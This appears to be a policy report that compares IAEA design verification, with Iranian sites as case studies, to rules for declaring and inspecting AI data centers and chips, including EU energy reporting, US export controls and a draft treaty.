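Design verification works best when the plant is built on site. Some small reactors would instead consist of modules built in a factory and shipped to the customer. If the factory seals a module before inspectors have looked inside, they can later check its outer dimensions and connections, but not whether it contains an extra channel for uranium targets.

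One remedy is to inspect the module at the factory. The IAEA's 2014 guide already allows for technical visits to suppliers when inspectors need to see equipment before the operator installs it somewhere inaccessible. For a sealed module, inspectors could examine the interior, attach an IAEA seal and check the seal when the module arrives.

Inspectors' right to visit the factory that builds a reactor is less clear. Paragraph 48 of the template provides for visits to "facilities", and a factory that has never held nuclear material does not easily fit that term. The factory may also be in a different country from the reactor. Inspectors might therefore need the consent of both the manufacturer and its government. They would have a stronger claim to access if the factory also loaded the fuel, because a plant that handles reactor fuel normally has to be declared in its own right, at least in a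 state without nuclear weapons.

Timing is another difficulty. Modified Code 3.1 applies once the customer state decides to build, but a factory that produces modules in series might finish one before that customer places an order.

The IAEA also encourages safeguards by design, which means considering safeguards from the start of design. *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design* (2024), by Whitlock of the IAEA, describes guidance for designers, equipment suppliers and prospective buyers as well as national authorities. According to the 2016 guide, an operator can include safeguards features in its bidding documents, which then commit the supplier commercially. A contract could provide for factory visits in the same way.

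But safeguards by design is voluntary, and a buyer who intended to misuse the reactor would have little reason to ask for factory visits. That buyer would still need the manufacturer's help to hide a channel inside a sealed module. A foreign company that sells the same design to many customers would risk its whole business by helping. A state-owned manufacturer that supplies its own government would have less to lose, so factory visits would matter most in that case.

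## What has checking declared designs caught and missed?

A check of declared designs can fail if the operator alters a plant after declaring it, or if the state declares the plant late or never declares it. The IAEA's reports on Iran describe disputes over all three. Inspectors caught one altered plant within days. Design checks are much less effective against late declarations, and they can't find an undeclared plant, because inspectors have no drawings of it and don't know where to go.

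### Altered piping at Fordow in 2023

Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near the Iranian city of Qom. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Each centrifuge raises that share only slightly, so operators pipe many of them together into a cascade. The pipe connections affect what a cascade can produce, so they are part of the declared design.

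In November 2022, Iran updated its design information questionnaire (DIQ) for Fordow to say that two linked cascades, each with 166 IR-6 centrifuges, would enrich uranium from at most 5% to as much as 60%. A bomb needs about 90%, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors confirmed on 22 November that the cascades matched the new description.

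On 21 January 2023, inspectors arrived without notice and found the two cascades connected in a "substantially different" way, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). The enrichment levels of the uranium going in and coming out were still as declared, so accounting for the uranium alone might not have revealed the change.

Iran said it had changed the connections on 16 January, after another unannounced inspection earlier that day. By that account, the change had existed for five days. If the inspectors examined the cascades closely on 16 January, the change could not have existed for longer than that, even if Iran's date was wrong.

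The IAEA wrote to Iran on 23 January that Iran should have declared the change before making it, as Article 45 of its safeguards agreement requires. Two days later, Iran supplied an updated questionnaire and inspectors verified the new design. The change itself was hardly in doubt, because Iran had given the IAEA a date for it and a new description of the plant. Even so, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization publicly called the IAEA's report "incorrect", according to Crisis Group, a research organization that studies conflicts.

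Inspectors found the new connections during an unannounced routine inspection, and design information verification (DIV) followed. A yearly DIV could have missed them for months. The IAEA had told Iran in November 2022 that it intended to visit Fordow more often. One of the two cascades had modified pipework that made it easier to reconfigure.

Frequent visits matter most when an operator can quickly make and undo a change, as with pipes at Fordow or network cables in a data center. If inspectors come at random, on average once every five days, a change that lasts one day has about an 82% chance of falling entirely between visits. The chance drops to 37% for a change that lasts five days and 5% for one that lasts fifteen. If inspectors came at random only once a year on average, the fifteen-day change would have a 96% chance of falling between visits.

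That same month, inspectors took samples where Fordow's product leaves the cascades. Some particles contained up to 83.7% uranium-235, well above the declared 60%. Iran offered an explanation and additional data. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), the agency judged this information "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation, which is weaker than confirming it, and had no further questions at that stage. That spring, the IAEA installed a device at Fordow to monitor the enrichment level, so it would no longer depend only on samples from occasional visits.

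### Routine checks at Bushehr

Most design checks don't lead to a dispute. Even in Iran, they have continued at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which the IAEA normally verifies every quarter. In early June 2026, inspectors spent three days there, carrying out an inspection and a design information verification (DIV) and examining recently updated questionnaires for all three declared units, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

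The inspectors returned in September and October. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a condensed Persian version of the IAEA's report of 13 November, says that they verified the physical inventory and checked the design information. They also prepared to verify spent fuel before the operator moves it to a new dry store, probably in 2027. The IAEA knew about this change to the plant in advance and could adapt its checks, which it couldn't do at Fordow.

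The IAEA stopped even this routine verification in Iran when the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. Satellite images later showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. Inspectors were nevertheless back by June.

Visits like these show that a large plant can operate under repeated design checks, but not how well inspectors detect changes. If inspectors find nothing, either the plant matches its design or they missed something, and outsiders can't tell which.

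### Fordow declared late in 2009

Iran first told the IAEA about Fordow on 21 September 2009, when construction was already well advanced. Iran said the work had begun in the second half of 2007, but the IAEA had satellite images showing construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006.

Inspectors first visited in October 2009. As far as they could see, the plant matched the design Iran had just submitted, and it contained no centrifuges yet. But the IAEA had received the design at least two years after construction began, too late for inspectors to observe the excavation of the halls.

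DIV can do little about this delay. Once the state has declared a plant, inspectors can ask for construction records and compare them with old satellite images, as the IAEA did at Fordow. This can show that the declaration was late, but it can't replace earlier visits.

Whether Iran had missed a deadline depended on which version of Code 3.1 applied. Iran was still on time under the original 180-day rule, because Fordow was not expected to start operating until 2011, but it was years late under the modified rule.

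### Can a state suspend the early deadline?

Iran accepted modified Code 3.1 in 2003. In March 2007 it told the IAEA that it was suspending the modified version, which its parliament had not ratified, and going back to the original. It applied the modified version again under the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, but stopped on 23 February 2021.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) quotes a February 2024 letter in which Iran set out its current position. Iran said that "implementation of modified code 3.1 is suspended", that its legal obligation was now the original version of the code, and that it would provide information about new plants "in due time".

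The IAEA replies that Iran can't make this change alone. Code 3.1 is part of the subsidiary arrangements, which can change only if both sides agree, under Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement. The agreement also has no mechanism for suspending them. The IAEA adds that the 2015 deal has no legal effect on these obligations, so Iran could not drop the rule just because the deal had broken down.

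The IAEA has the better case on the wording. If either party could return to the old deadline whenever it liked, the requirement for agreement would mean very little. Iran's argument that its parliament did not vote on the modified rule is also weak, since states usually accept the rule without a parliamentary vote.

The seriousness of the breach is less clear. In his 2009 statement, the IAEA's legal adviser said that Iran's conduct was inconsistent with the subsidiary arrangements. But he found it difficult to conclude that following the old 180-day rule was in itself a breach of the safeguards agreement, because the agreement sets no exact deadline and the IAEA had for years accepted that rule as meeting its requirements. The IAEA now says that Iran's decision to stop applying the newer rule is contrary to Article 39 of the agreement as well as to the subsidiary arrangements.

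In June 2023, Iran's atomic energy organization announced that it had chosen locations for new reactors. That November, its head said excavation for the main building of one of them, the IR-360, would start within days. The IAEA asked for preliminary designs but received none. Under Iran's reading of the disputed rules, nothing was due yet, while under the IAEA's reading the information was already late.

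Inspectors may still ask to visit during construction, but without a design they can't tell whether a tunnel or an extra room belongs there. The IAEA says the missing information "significantly obstructs" its ability to verify the new plants.

Iran declared the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and the inspection never took place. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It had not seen the design plans either. The IAEA therefore can't tell whether Iran met even the 180-day deadline.

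### Sites Iran never declared

The IAEA has identified four places where it believes Iran carried out or planned nuclear-related work without declaring it. It concluded that at one of them, Varamin, Iran ran a pilot plant between 1999 and 2003 that processed uranium ore and converted it into other forms. Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004. Inspectors took samples there in August 2020, about 17 years after the plant stopped, and still found particles of processed uranium.

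The IAEA believes Iran stored containers at Turquzabad that held nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment. Satellite images showed scraping and landscaping there from November 2018. When inspectors took samples in February 2019, they found several types of uranium particles, including some that the work at Varamin could not explain. The agency believes some of the containers were removed intact in 2018, but it doesn't know where they went.

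Iran denies any nuclear activity or storage at either site and says it has declared all its nuclear material and activities. The particles are good evidence that uranium was present, but they don't show how much. The account of what happened at each site also rests on the IAEA's evaluation of other information, which Iran disputes.

Iran had cleaned up and levelled the Lavisan-Shian site by 2004, and the IAEA later decided that more samples would be of no use. It concludes that Iran drilled and processed a uranium metal disc there. At the fourth site, Marivan, it concludes that Iran carried out explosive experiments to prepare for using neutron detectors. The agency also found depleted uranium particles in another part of Marivan, and in 2023 it accepted that laboratory equipment from an old mine could have been their source. It no longer treats these two sites as open issues but has not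 withdrawn its conclusions.

None of these findings came from DIV. The IAEA compared information from many sources, questioned Iran and then requested access under the additional protocol, which Iran was applying at the time.

Accounts from a declared plant can also provide clues, sometimes decades later. In 2022, Iran dissolved waste and metal that a Tehran laboratory had sent to its uranium conversion plant in Isfahan. The waste contained less uranium than Iran had declared in 2003 and 2004. The IAEA then re-examined the laboratory's experiments of 1995 to 2000 and found more uranium unaccounted for than measurement error could explain. Iran says this evaluation is wrong. Even if the IAEA is right, the shortage doesn't show where the missing uranium went.

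### Correct declarations and complete declarations

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the state had to declare. A drawing of Fordow's cascades in January 2023 would have been correct if it showed them as they were. A list of Iran's plants that left out Varamin would be incomplete even if every line in it were correct.

DIV mainly tests whether a declaration is correct. It can also test whether the declaration of a plant is complete, such as by finding a room the drawings leave out. But inspectors would have to examine the whole country to show by this method that no undeclared plant exists.

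The IAEA's duty to check that declarations are complete goes back to the negotiations on its 1972 template, when one state proposed limiting inspections to the material each state had reported and the others rejected this. For the next two decades, though, the IAEA mostly checked declared material at declared plants. In 1991 it uncovered a hidden nuclear programme in Iraq, which had a safeguards agreement throughout. The IAEA's board confirmed in 1995 that safeguards should verify that declarations are both correct and complete.

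The IAEA's members asked it to verify the completeness of South Africa's declarations in 1991, and its board did the same for North Korea's in 1993. Both requests came before the board approved the model additional protocol in 1997. This counts against the argument, made by a few states, that the duty to check completeness comes only from the additional protocol and so would not apply to a state without one.

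A right to check completeness is of little use unless inspectors can reach the places they suspect. Under the basic agreement, the IAEA can ask for a special inspection, which may go beyond the agreed locations. It asked for one in North Korea in 1993, after its own checks had found inconsistencies and satellite images from a member state had pointed to two undeclared sites. North Korea refused access, so the IAEA's board reported it to the UN Security Council. The refusal was informative, but it left the original question about North Korea's plutonium unanswered.

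Under the additional protocol, inspectors could visit Turquzabad and Varamin without a special inspection. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021. The IAEA says that until Iran resumes applying it, the agency can't give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

### What happens when inspectors lose access

The IAEA stopped verification in Iran when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors. The two sides agreed on procedures for resuming inspections that September in Cairo, but Iran ended the agreement on 20 November. The second round of attacks, in February 2026, stopped inspectors' work again. Iran's 22 declared facilities were in the following position when the IAEA reported in June 2026:

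| Facilities | Number | Access since the February attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hit in June 2025, had held nuclear material | 7 | None |
| Hit in June 2025, reactor under construction | 1 | None |
| Isfahan enrichment plant, location unknown | 1 | None |
| Outside Bushehr, not hit in June 2025 | 10 | None |
| Units of the Bushehr power plant | 3 | Yes |

More than half of the facilities closed to inspectors were not hit in the June 2025 attacks, so damage alone does not explain the closures. Iran blames continuing military threats. According to Tabnak, it told the IAEA in a letter of 3 November 2026 that these threats had removed the conditions for normal safeguards. The IAEA acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but holds that Iran can't suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

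When inspectors lose access, the IAEA keeps its drawings, photographs and measurements, but they describe the plants as inspectors last saw them. Bombing, repairs and salvage may have changed the buildings since. Someone who later compares a damaged hall with the old drawings may find many differences and be unable to tell which ones Iran should have declared.

Satellite images fill only a small part of the gap. In early 2026, they showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The IAEA asked to verify both the design of the tunnels and the material inside. Iran replied the same day that the tunnels had been attacked and repeated its position on access. The images can't show what the vehicles carried, and satellite images couldn't have shown the change to the pipes at Fordow.

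The IAEA's knowledge of Iran's nuclear material also goes out of date. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. It can't say how much there is now or where it is. It has also had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, so it doesn't know how many Iran has. This makes an undeclared plant harder to rule out, because the IAEA can't check whether any centrifuges are missing from the declared plants.

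In September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In its November report, the agency says it can't conclude that Iran has not diverted declared material, which is not a finding that Iran has diverted any. At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran's ambassador answered that blaming Iran for the disruption confused the victim with the aggressor, according to Iran's state broadcaster (Press TV 2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*).

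The IAEA has proposed returning in small steps. For the Isfahan enrichment plant, it offered in February 2026 to begin by examining the design documents at an office in Tehran, so no one would have to enter a bombed site. At the damaged plants, inspectors would need new drawings, a new walk through the buildings and a new inventory before they could again detect an undeclared change.

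## What must data centers already declare?

No treaty requires operators to declare their data centers, but operators and their suppliers already report to governments for other reasons. European Union energy rules cover the buildings, and US security rules cover chips, clusters and the customers who use them.

The forty-rack data hall described earlier holds 2,880 Rubin chips and draws up to 9.2 MW. What its operator would have to declare depends on which of these rules applies.

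### Energy reports in the European Union

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, which is the combined nominal demand of their servers, storage and network equipment. Three Rubin racks would be enough to reach that threshold. The regulation is in force, and operators report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year.

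The operator files one report for each data center with its own physical location. A data center can be a single building or a group of buildings, and each data center on a shared campus needs its own report. The regulation contains no test for distinguishing one data center made up of several buildings from several data centers on one campus, so the same site could appear as one entry or several.

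Each report covers:

- the data center's name, owner, operator, municipality, type and opening date;
- its floor area, installed IT power, and backup arrangements for power and cooling;
- its total energy use, the share used by computing equipment, and figures on water, waste heat and renewable energy;
- a performance score for its servers and the capacity of its storage;
- its external bandwidth and the amount of data that came in and went out.

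The list does not include the number or type of AI chips, so a 9.2 MW entry could be the Rubin hall or a building full of ordinary servers. The server score does not reliably distinguish the two, because an operator may take it from a table of values for CPUs, the general-purpose processors, while an AI server does most of its work on GPUs. The traffic figures cover only data entering and leaving the computer rooms, not data moving between the chips.

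The rules on measuring energy are more precise. The operator must measure total energy where it enters the data center, with a separate figure for backup generators. The operator normally measures the computing equipment's energy at its uninterruptible power supplies. These locations work much like key measurement points in a nuclear plant. If 80 GWh enters in a year and 64 GWh reaches the computing equipment, the remaining 16 GWh went to cooling, other overheads and losses.

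Annual figures don't show changes during the year. If a data center has 4 MW installed for nine months and 12 MW for the last three, the operator reports the weighted average, 6 MW. The reports also arrive late. If a data center opens in January 2026, its first report is due in May 2027, about sixteen months later. Under the IAEA's modified Code 3.1, by contrast, a state must submit a preliminary design for a nuclear facility before construction starts.

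Operators send the figures to a European database, either directly or through a national scheme. The Commission can see every report, and each member state can see those from its own territory. Both must keep the figures for individual data centers confidential, so the public sees only totals and averages. Separately, a 2023 EU energy efficiency directive requires member states to make operators publish information about their own data centers, including energy use. Operators may withhold information that the law protects as a trade secret or as confidential.

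Operators must keep a record of their meters and measurement points for ten years, which would help an auditor. But the regulation gives nobody the right to visit a data center and sets no penalty for a false report, so enforcement depends on other laws.

The database can't show what share of operators comply, because it gives the number of data centers that reported but not the number that should have. Calculating a compliance rate from a count of reporting sites, such as the sample by country in *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability*, also requires an independent estimate of how many sites exceed 500 kW.

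An operator can also submit an incomplete report and still comply. In the first reporting round, in 2024, it could leave out even its energy use if it gave a technical reason. In the first two rounds, colocation operators, which rent space to customers who install their own servers, could report server and storage capacity for only part of their floor area. Even now, the capacity figures need to cover only equipment installed since the regulation took effect in June 2024.

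A draft European Commission regulation (2026) would reuse some of the reported data for a label. The label would give a data center's name, operator and location, and the draft would grade water use from A to G. A standard label could make individual sites easier to compare.

### The US attempt to register clusters

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, used the cluster as its unit. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power to the Commerce Department. Until the department set its own criteria, a cluster counted if:

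- its machines were all in a single data center;
- a network of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them;
- it had a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training.

The connection could be indirect. Two machines belonged to the same cluster if each had a fast link to a third.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then proposed a reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines share a data center. Two neighbouring buildings with a fast link between them could therefore have counted as one cluster. The proposal still used the phrase "data center networking", which leaves it unclear whether a link between distant campuses would count.

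The forty-rack hall reaches 1.008 × 10²⁰ operations per second by NVIDIA's 4-bit training rating, just over the threshold. It would fall below the threshold with one rack fewer. Each half would also be exempt if the link between the two halves ran at 300 gigabits per second or less.

The threshold does not specify a number format either. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a 16-bit format, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to be reportable. If 4-bit operations count, a single 9 MW hall would now reach the threshold, which only giant sites could reach in 2023.

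Under the proposal, US companies, including their foreign branches, would have notified BIS each quarter of clusters they had acquired and those they planned to acquire in the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions. The six-month period is close to the notice required by the IAEA's original 180-day rule.

BIS's questions had to cover a list of topics, mostly about AI models, such as who owned them and how companies protected and tested them. The list left out the location and computing power of a cluster, although the executive order required companies to report both. BIS could have added questions about these, because the list was not exhaustive.

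BIS relied for its authority on the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to inspect records, premises and property where necessary to enforce it. This power is broad, but the proposal did not provide for routine visits.

The government collected some information through a mandatory survey, which BIS sent in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning powerful AI models. BIS later estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the proposed thresholds for models and clusters.

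The quarterly reports never began. BIS had not finalized the rule by mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that the proposed rule was meant to implement.

### Export licenses for AI chips

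The United States still collects information about some foreign data centers through export controls, which BIS also administers. The license applicant is often the chip supplier, which has to get the information from the data center.

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so that different number formats can be compared. An H100 scores about 16,000, and a Rubin chip scores about 140,000 based on NVIDIA's training rating.

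The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January 2026, sets conditions for applications to export chips no more powerful than roughly an NVIDIA H200 to China and Macau. If the applicant meets them, BIS considers the application case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse.

The applicant must describe the physical security at the receiving site and how the recipient screens its customers. It must also list any remote customers from eight countries and territories, including China and Russia. An independent US laboratory must review every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than declared, though it may test only a sample of them.

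The rule also caps exports of each chip to China and Macau at half the total computing performance shipped to US customers. Applicants must supply the shipment figures BIS needs to check this. These figures give a rough account of chip flows between countries, but they don't show where the chips are after delivery.

A second rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers remote access. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP to certain foreign companies. Those companies have their headquarters, or a parent company's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the total includes capacity at "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads. The unit here is the computing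 power available to a customer, even if it comes from several buildings.

The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). About 86 Rubin chips, or 3% of the forty-rack hall, are enough to reach it. A customer that rented 80 Rubin chips from each of two unconnected data centers would appear to stay below the threshold at both.

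The rule can also apply to chips already in place. An operator that later starts renting that much capacity to one of these companies needs authorization from BIS. Operators that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how data centers screen their customers. If a data center won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

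The November rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments to recipients with US headquarters are exempt but must be reported. Katten says the recipients must report monthly, while Morrison Foerster says in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the exporter or whoever passes the chips on must report.

Two broader attempts to control chip exports failed. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a worldwide license requirement and a scheme for approving data-center operators in advance. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November rule formally rescinded it, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department also drafted a rule requiring US approval for AI chip exports to any country but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's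 *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

### Who can check the answers

| Rule | Unit | Threshold | Main information | Recipient | Checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2024/1364 | Data center | 500 kW of installed IT power | Energy, water, floor area, server capacity, traffic | Member states and the Commission; operators also publish part | Operators keep metering records | In force |
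| US Executive Order 14110 | Cluster in one data center | 10²⁰ operations per second; network over 100 Gbit/s | Existence, location, computing power | Commerce Department | Powers under the Defense Production Act | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US proposed rule, 2024 | Cluster | Over 10²⁰ operations per second; network over 300 Gbit/s | Current and planned clusters; answers to questions | BIS | Powers under the Defense Production Act | Not in force |
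| US export rule, January 2026 | Chips in a license application | No minimum number of chips | Chip performance, site security, remote customers | BIS | Laboratory tests; BIS's own checks | Took effect in January 2026 |
| US export rule, November 2026 | Computing power provided to a company | Over 12 million TPP | Customers' ownership and use | BIS | Suppliers' checks on data centers | In force |

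The energy reports and the export records are hard to combine. An EU report on the forty-rack hall would give its power but not its chips, and an export application could give the chips but not the energy they later used. An official with both could check whether 2,880 chips were plausible for a 9.2 MW hall. BIS receives the license applications but not the full energy reports, so it would have to rely on whatever the operator publishes.

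BIS already advises exporters to make a simple version of this comparison. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) quotes BIS guidance from May 2025 on warning signs that chips might be diverted. One sign is that a data center can't confirm it has enough power, cooling or space for the chips it is buying. The guidance also recommends closer scrutiny of data centers that can run 10 MW or more of servers with advanced chips, a threshold slightly above the power of the forty-rack hall.

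None of these rules sets up repeated visits like the IAEA's design information verification (DIV). The Defense Production Act comes closest because it covers premises as well as records. For the January export rule, BIS says it will routinely confirm applicants' statements by "any methods it deems appropriate", but in practice it would need the host country's consent to inspect a data center abroad.

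BIS can pressure a foreign data center mainly by controlling its supply of chips. An operator that refuses to answer questions may not get the chips it ordered. This threat is weaker once the chips have arrived, especially if the operator doesn't plan to buy more.

Malaysia may soon require data centers to report their GPU imports and power use in the same declaration. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that they would have to disclose both, according to The Vanguard USA.

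## Which unit should AI compute be accounted in?

The data hall is usually the best unit for counting AI chips. It has walls and doors, one operator normally controls it, and inspectors can count its contents fairly quickly. It is a poor unit for recording what the chips do, because one training run can use several halls, or sites hundreds of kilometres apart. An AI agreement would therefore need two accounts that inspectors can check against each other, one listing the chips in each place and the other listing the chip-hours used by each job.

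### Adapting the nuclear criteria

The nuclear rules suggest five questions about any accounting unit, several of which come from paragraph 46(b) of the IAEA's template. Can inspectors see the unit's boundary? Can someone measure everything that crosses it? Is one party responsible for what is inside? Does the unit stay the same from one inventory to the next? How many commercial secrets does its account reveal?

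Some of the criteria need changing for chips. Chips can be counted, so measurement error doesn't limit the size of a unit. But chips can be moved during a count, so a unit should be small enough for inspectors to count while the operator keeps everything in place.

The boundary has to include network links as well as doors, because a chip inside the walls can work with distant chips through a cable. The operator therefore has to declare both, and inspectors might monitor the links with network taps, which copy or fingerprint the passing data.

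Responsibility is also harder to assign in a data center. A nuclear plant normally has one operator, who knows what the plant is doing, while a data center may have a landlord, a hardware owner and many customers. Whoever controls physical access can account for the chips but may not know what they are computing.

A special accounting area can hide the details of a nuclear process, but it would not hide the number of chips, which an AI company may regard as a secret. A larger unit would give more protection because the company would declare only a total.

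### A campus with four halls

Suppose an operator has a campus with 100 MW of IT power, in four halls of 25 MW each. Halls 1 to 3 each hold 100 Rubin racks, which contain 7,200 chips and draw up to 23 MW. Hall 4 holds 170 racks of older Blackwell chips. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives up to 72 chips and about 140 kW for a Blackwell rack, so Hall 4 would hold 12,240 chips and draw about 23.8 MW. The campus has 33,840 chips in all.

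The operator sells this capacity as part of a cloud region that also includes sites B and C, which have 14,400 Rubin chips each. The region has 62,640 chips in total.

During the year, technicians move eight racks from Hall 1 to Hall 2. The operator replaces everything in Hall 4 with 100 Rubin racks and sells the old ones. For 60 days, a training run uses 28,800 chips, half of them in Halls 1 and 2 and half at site B. The table treats these three events separately.

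| Unit | Eight racks move | Hall 4 is refitted | Training run at two sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 576 changes of location | 12,240 removals, 7,200 additions | 1,440 hours for each of 28,800 chips |
| Rack | 8 changes of location | 170 removals, 100 additions | 103,680 chip-hours for each of 400 racks |
| Data hall | Hall 1 loses 576 chips, Hall 2 gains 576 | Hall 4 falls from 12,240 chips to 7,200 | 20.7 million chip-hours across Halls 1 and 2 |
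| Campus | No change | Total falls from 33,840 chips to 28,800 | 20.7 million chip-hours |
| Cloud region | No change | Total falls from 62,640 chips to 57,600 | 41.5 million chip-hours |

An account for the whole campus can be slow to reveal a loss. If each hall has its own account and someone takes a tray of four chips during the move, the records will show 576 chips leaving Hall 1 but only 572 arriving at Hall 2. The mismatch appears as soon as Hall 2 counts the delivery. The campus account has no entry for the move, so the loss appears only at the next full count.

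Giving each rack its own account would locate losses more precisely, but technicians often open racks. A hall with 7,200 Rubin chips has 1,800 trays. If technicians replace 1% of them each month, the rack accounts would have 18 removals and 18 additions a month. If the workshop and spare parts are inside the hall, none of those trays crosses the hall's boundary.

After the refit, Hall 4 has 41% fewer chips and uses slightly less power, but its rated capacity doubles from about 122,000 petaflops to 252,000. The account therefore has to record each chip's model as well as the number of chips.

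If the operator sent the old racks to site B instead of selling them, the region's total would rise to 69,840. The region's account would show 7,200 new chips but not the transfer of 12,240 old ones between sites, so an inspector would not know where to look for them.

The training run doesn't change the stock at any level, so it appears only in the chip-hours. If a rule applied to runs of more than 30 million chip-hours, an account for each campus would miss this run. The region's account would catch it, but only because site B is in the same region.

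### How the units compare

| Unit | Boundary | Crossings | Responsible party | Stability | Secrets revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The chip's own package | Followed by serial number | Hardware owner | Same chip until replaced | Exact hardware and repairs |
| Rack | A cabinet that technicians often open | Many small repairs | Hardware owner | Contents change often | Hardware and its arrangement |
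| Data hall | Walls, doors and cables | Few enough to watch | Usually one operator | Walls last; refits change the contents | Hardware in each hall |
| Campus | Site perimeter and outside cables | Gates are watchable; moves between halls don't show | One operator or several | Grows as builders add halls | Mainly the total |
| Cloud region | No single physical boundary | Too many routes | The seller, who may not own every building | Seller can add or regroup sites | Very little |

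The cloud region does worst on every test except secrecy, and it doesn't reliably contain a training run. According to *CrossPipe* (2025), customers often can't get a large block of GPUs in one region, so using GPUs in several regions is a practical alternative. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) describes scheduling that treats clusters in different regions as one pool.

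The hall is the best unit overall, but only if it is a physically separate room. If two halls share a loading bay and are separated only by a wire fence, the building is a better unit. The campus is still useful as the place inspectors visit and as a check on the total.

### MIRI's covered chip cluster

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

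The draft's unit is the covered chip cluster, a set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. The revised version also covers a set with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, which is what 16 H100s with 80 GB each would have. Chips count together if any of these is true:

- they are in the same place;
- the links between them exceed 25 gigabits per second;
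- they share workloads over a network.

This is much broader than the 2023 US definition, which covered only clusters inside a single data center.

The threshold follows from the draft's limits on training. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. At 50% utilization in an 8-bit format, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. The 25-gigabit figure is meant to exceed any internet connection outside a data center, so that ordinary people don't break the rules by accident.

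Each country would have 120 days to bring all its covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them. Large data centers could stay where they are, in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely. The main rules are these:

- The register gives the location, type, quantity and interconnections of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and the country updates it at least every 90 days.
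- The country gives 14 days' notice before transferring any AI chips, the coalition's technical body has to approve the transfer, and inspectors may watch it.
- Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction.
- Nobody may split up a cluster or rotate chips among sites to avoid the rules.
- Inspectors must be able to reach the facilities, for example within 12 hours of an airport, and the technical body can require a country to use fewer sites.

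The country must then accept continuous on-site verification of total chip use. Methods could include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and devices on the chips. Operators might also have to declare their workloads, and the technical body could have some rerun to check the declarations. If these methods don't give enough assurance, the chips have to be switched off. Foreign inspectors could have less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military ones, which would have more automated checks.

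Scher and colleagues want the chips in known places because today's chips lack the security features needed for reliable remote monitoring. They think developing such features would probably take another two to five years.

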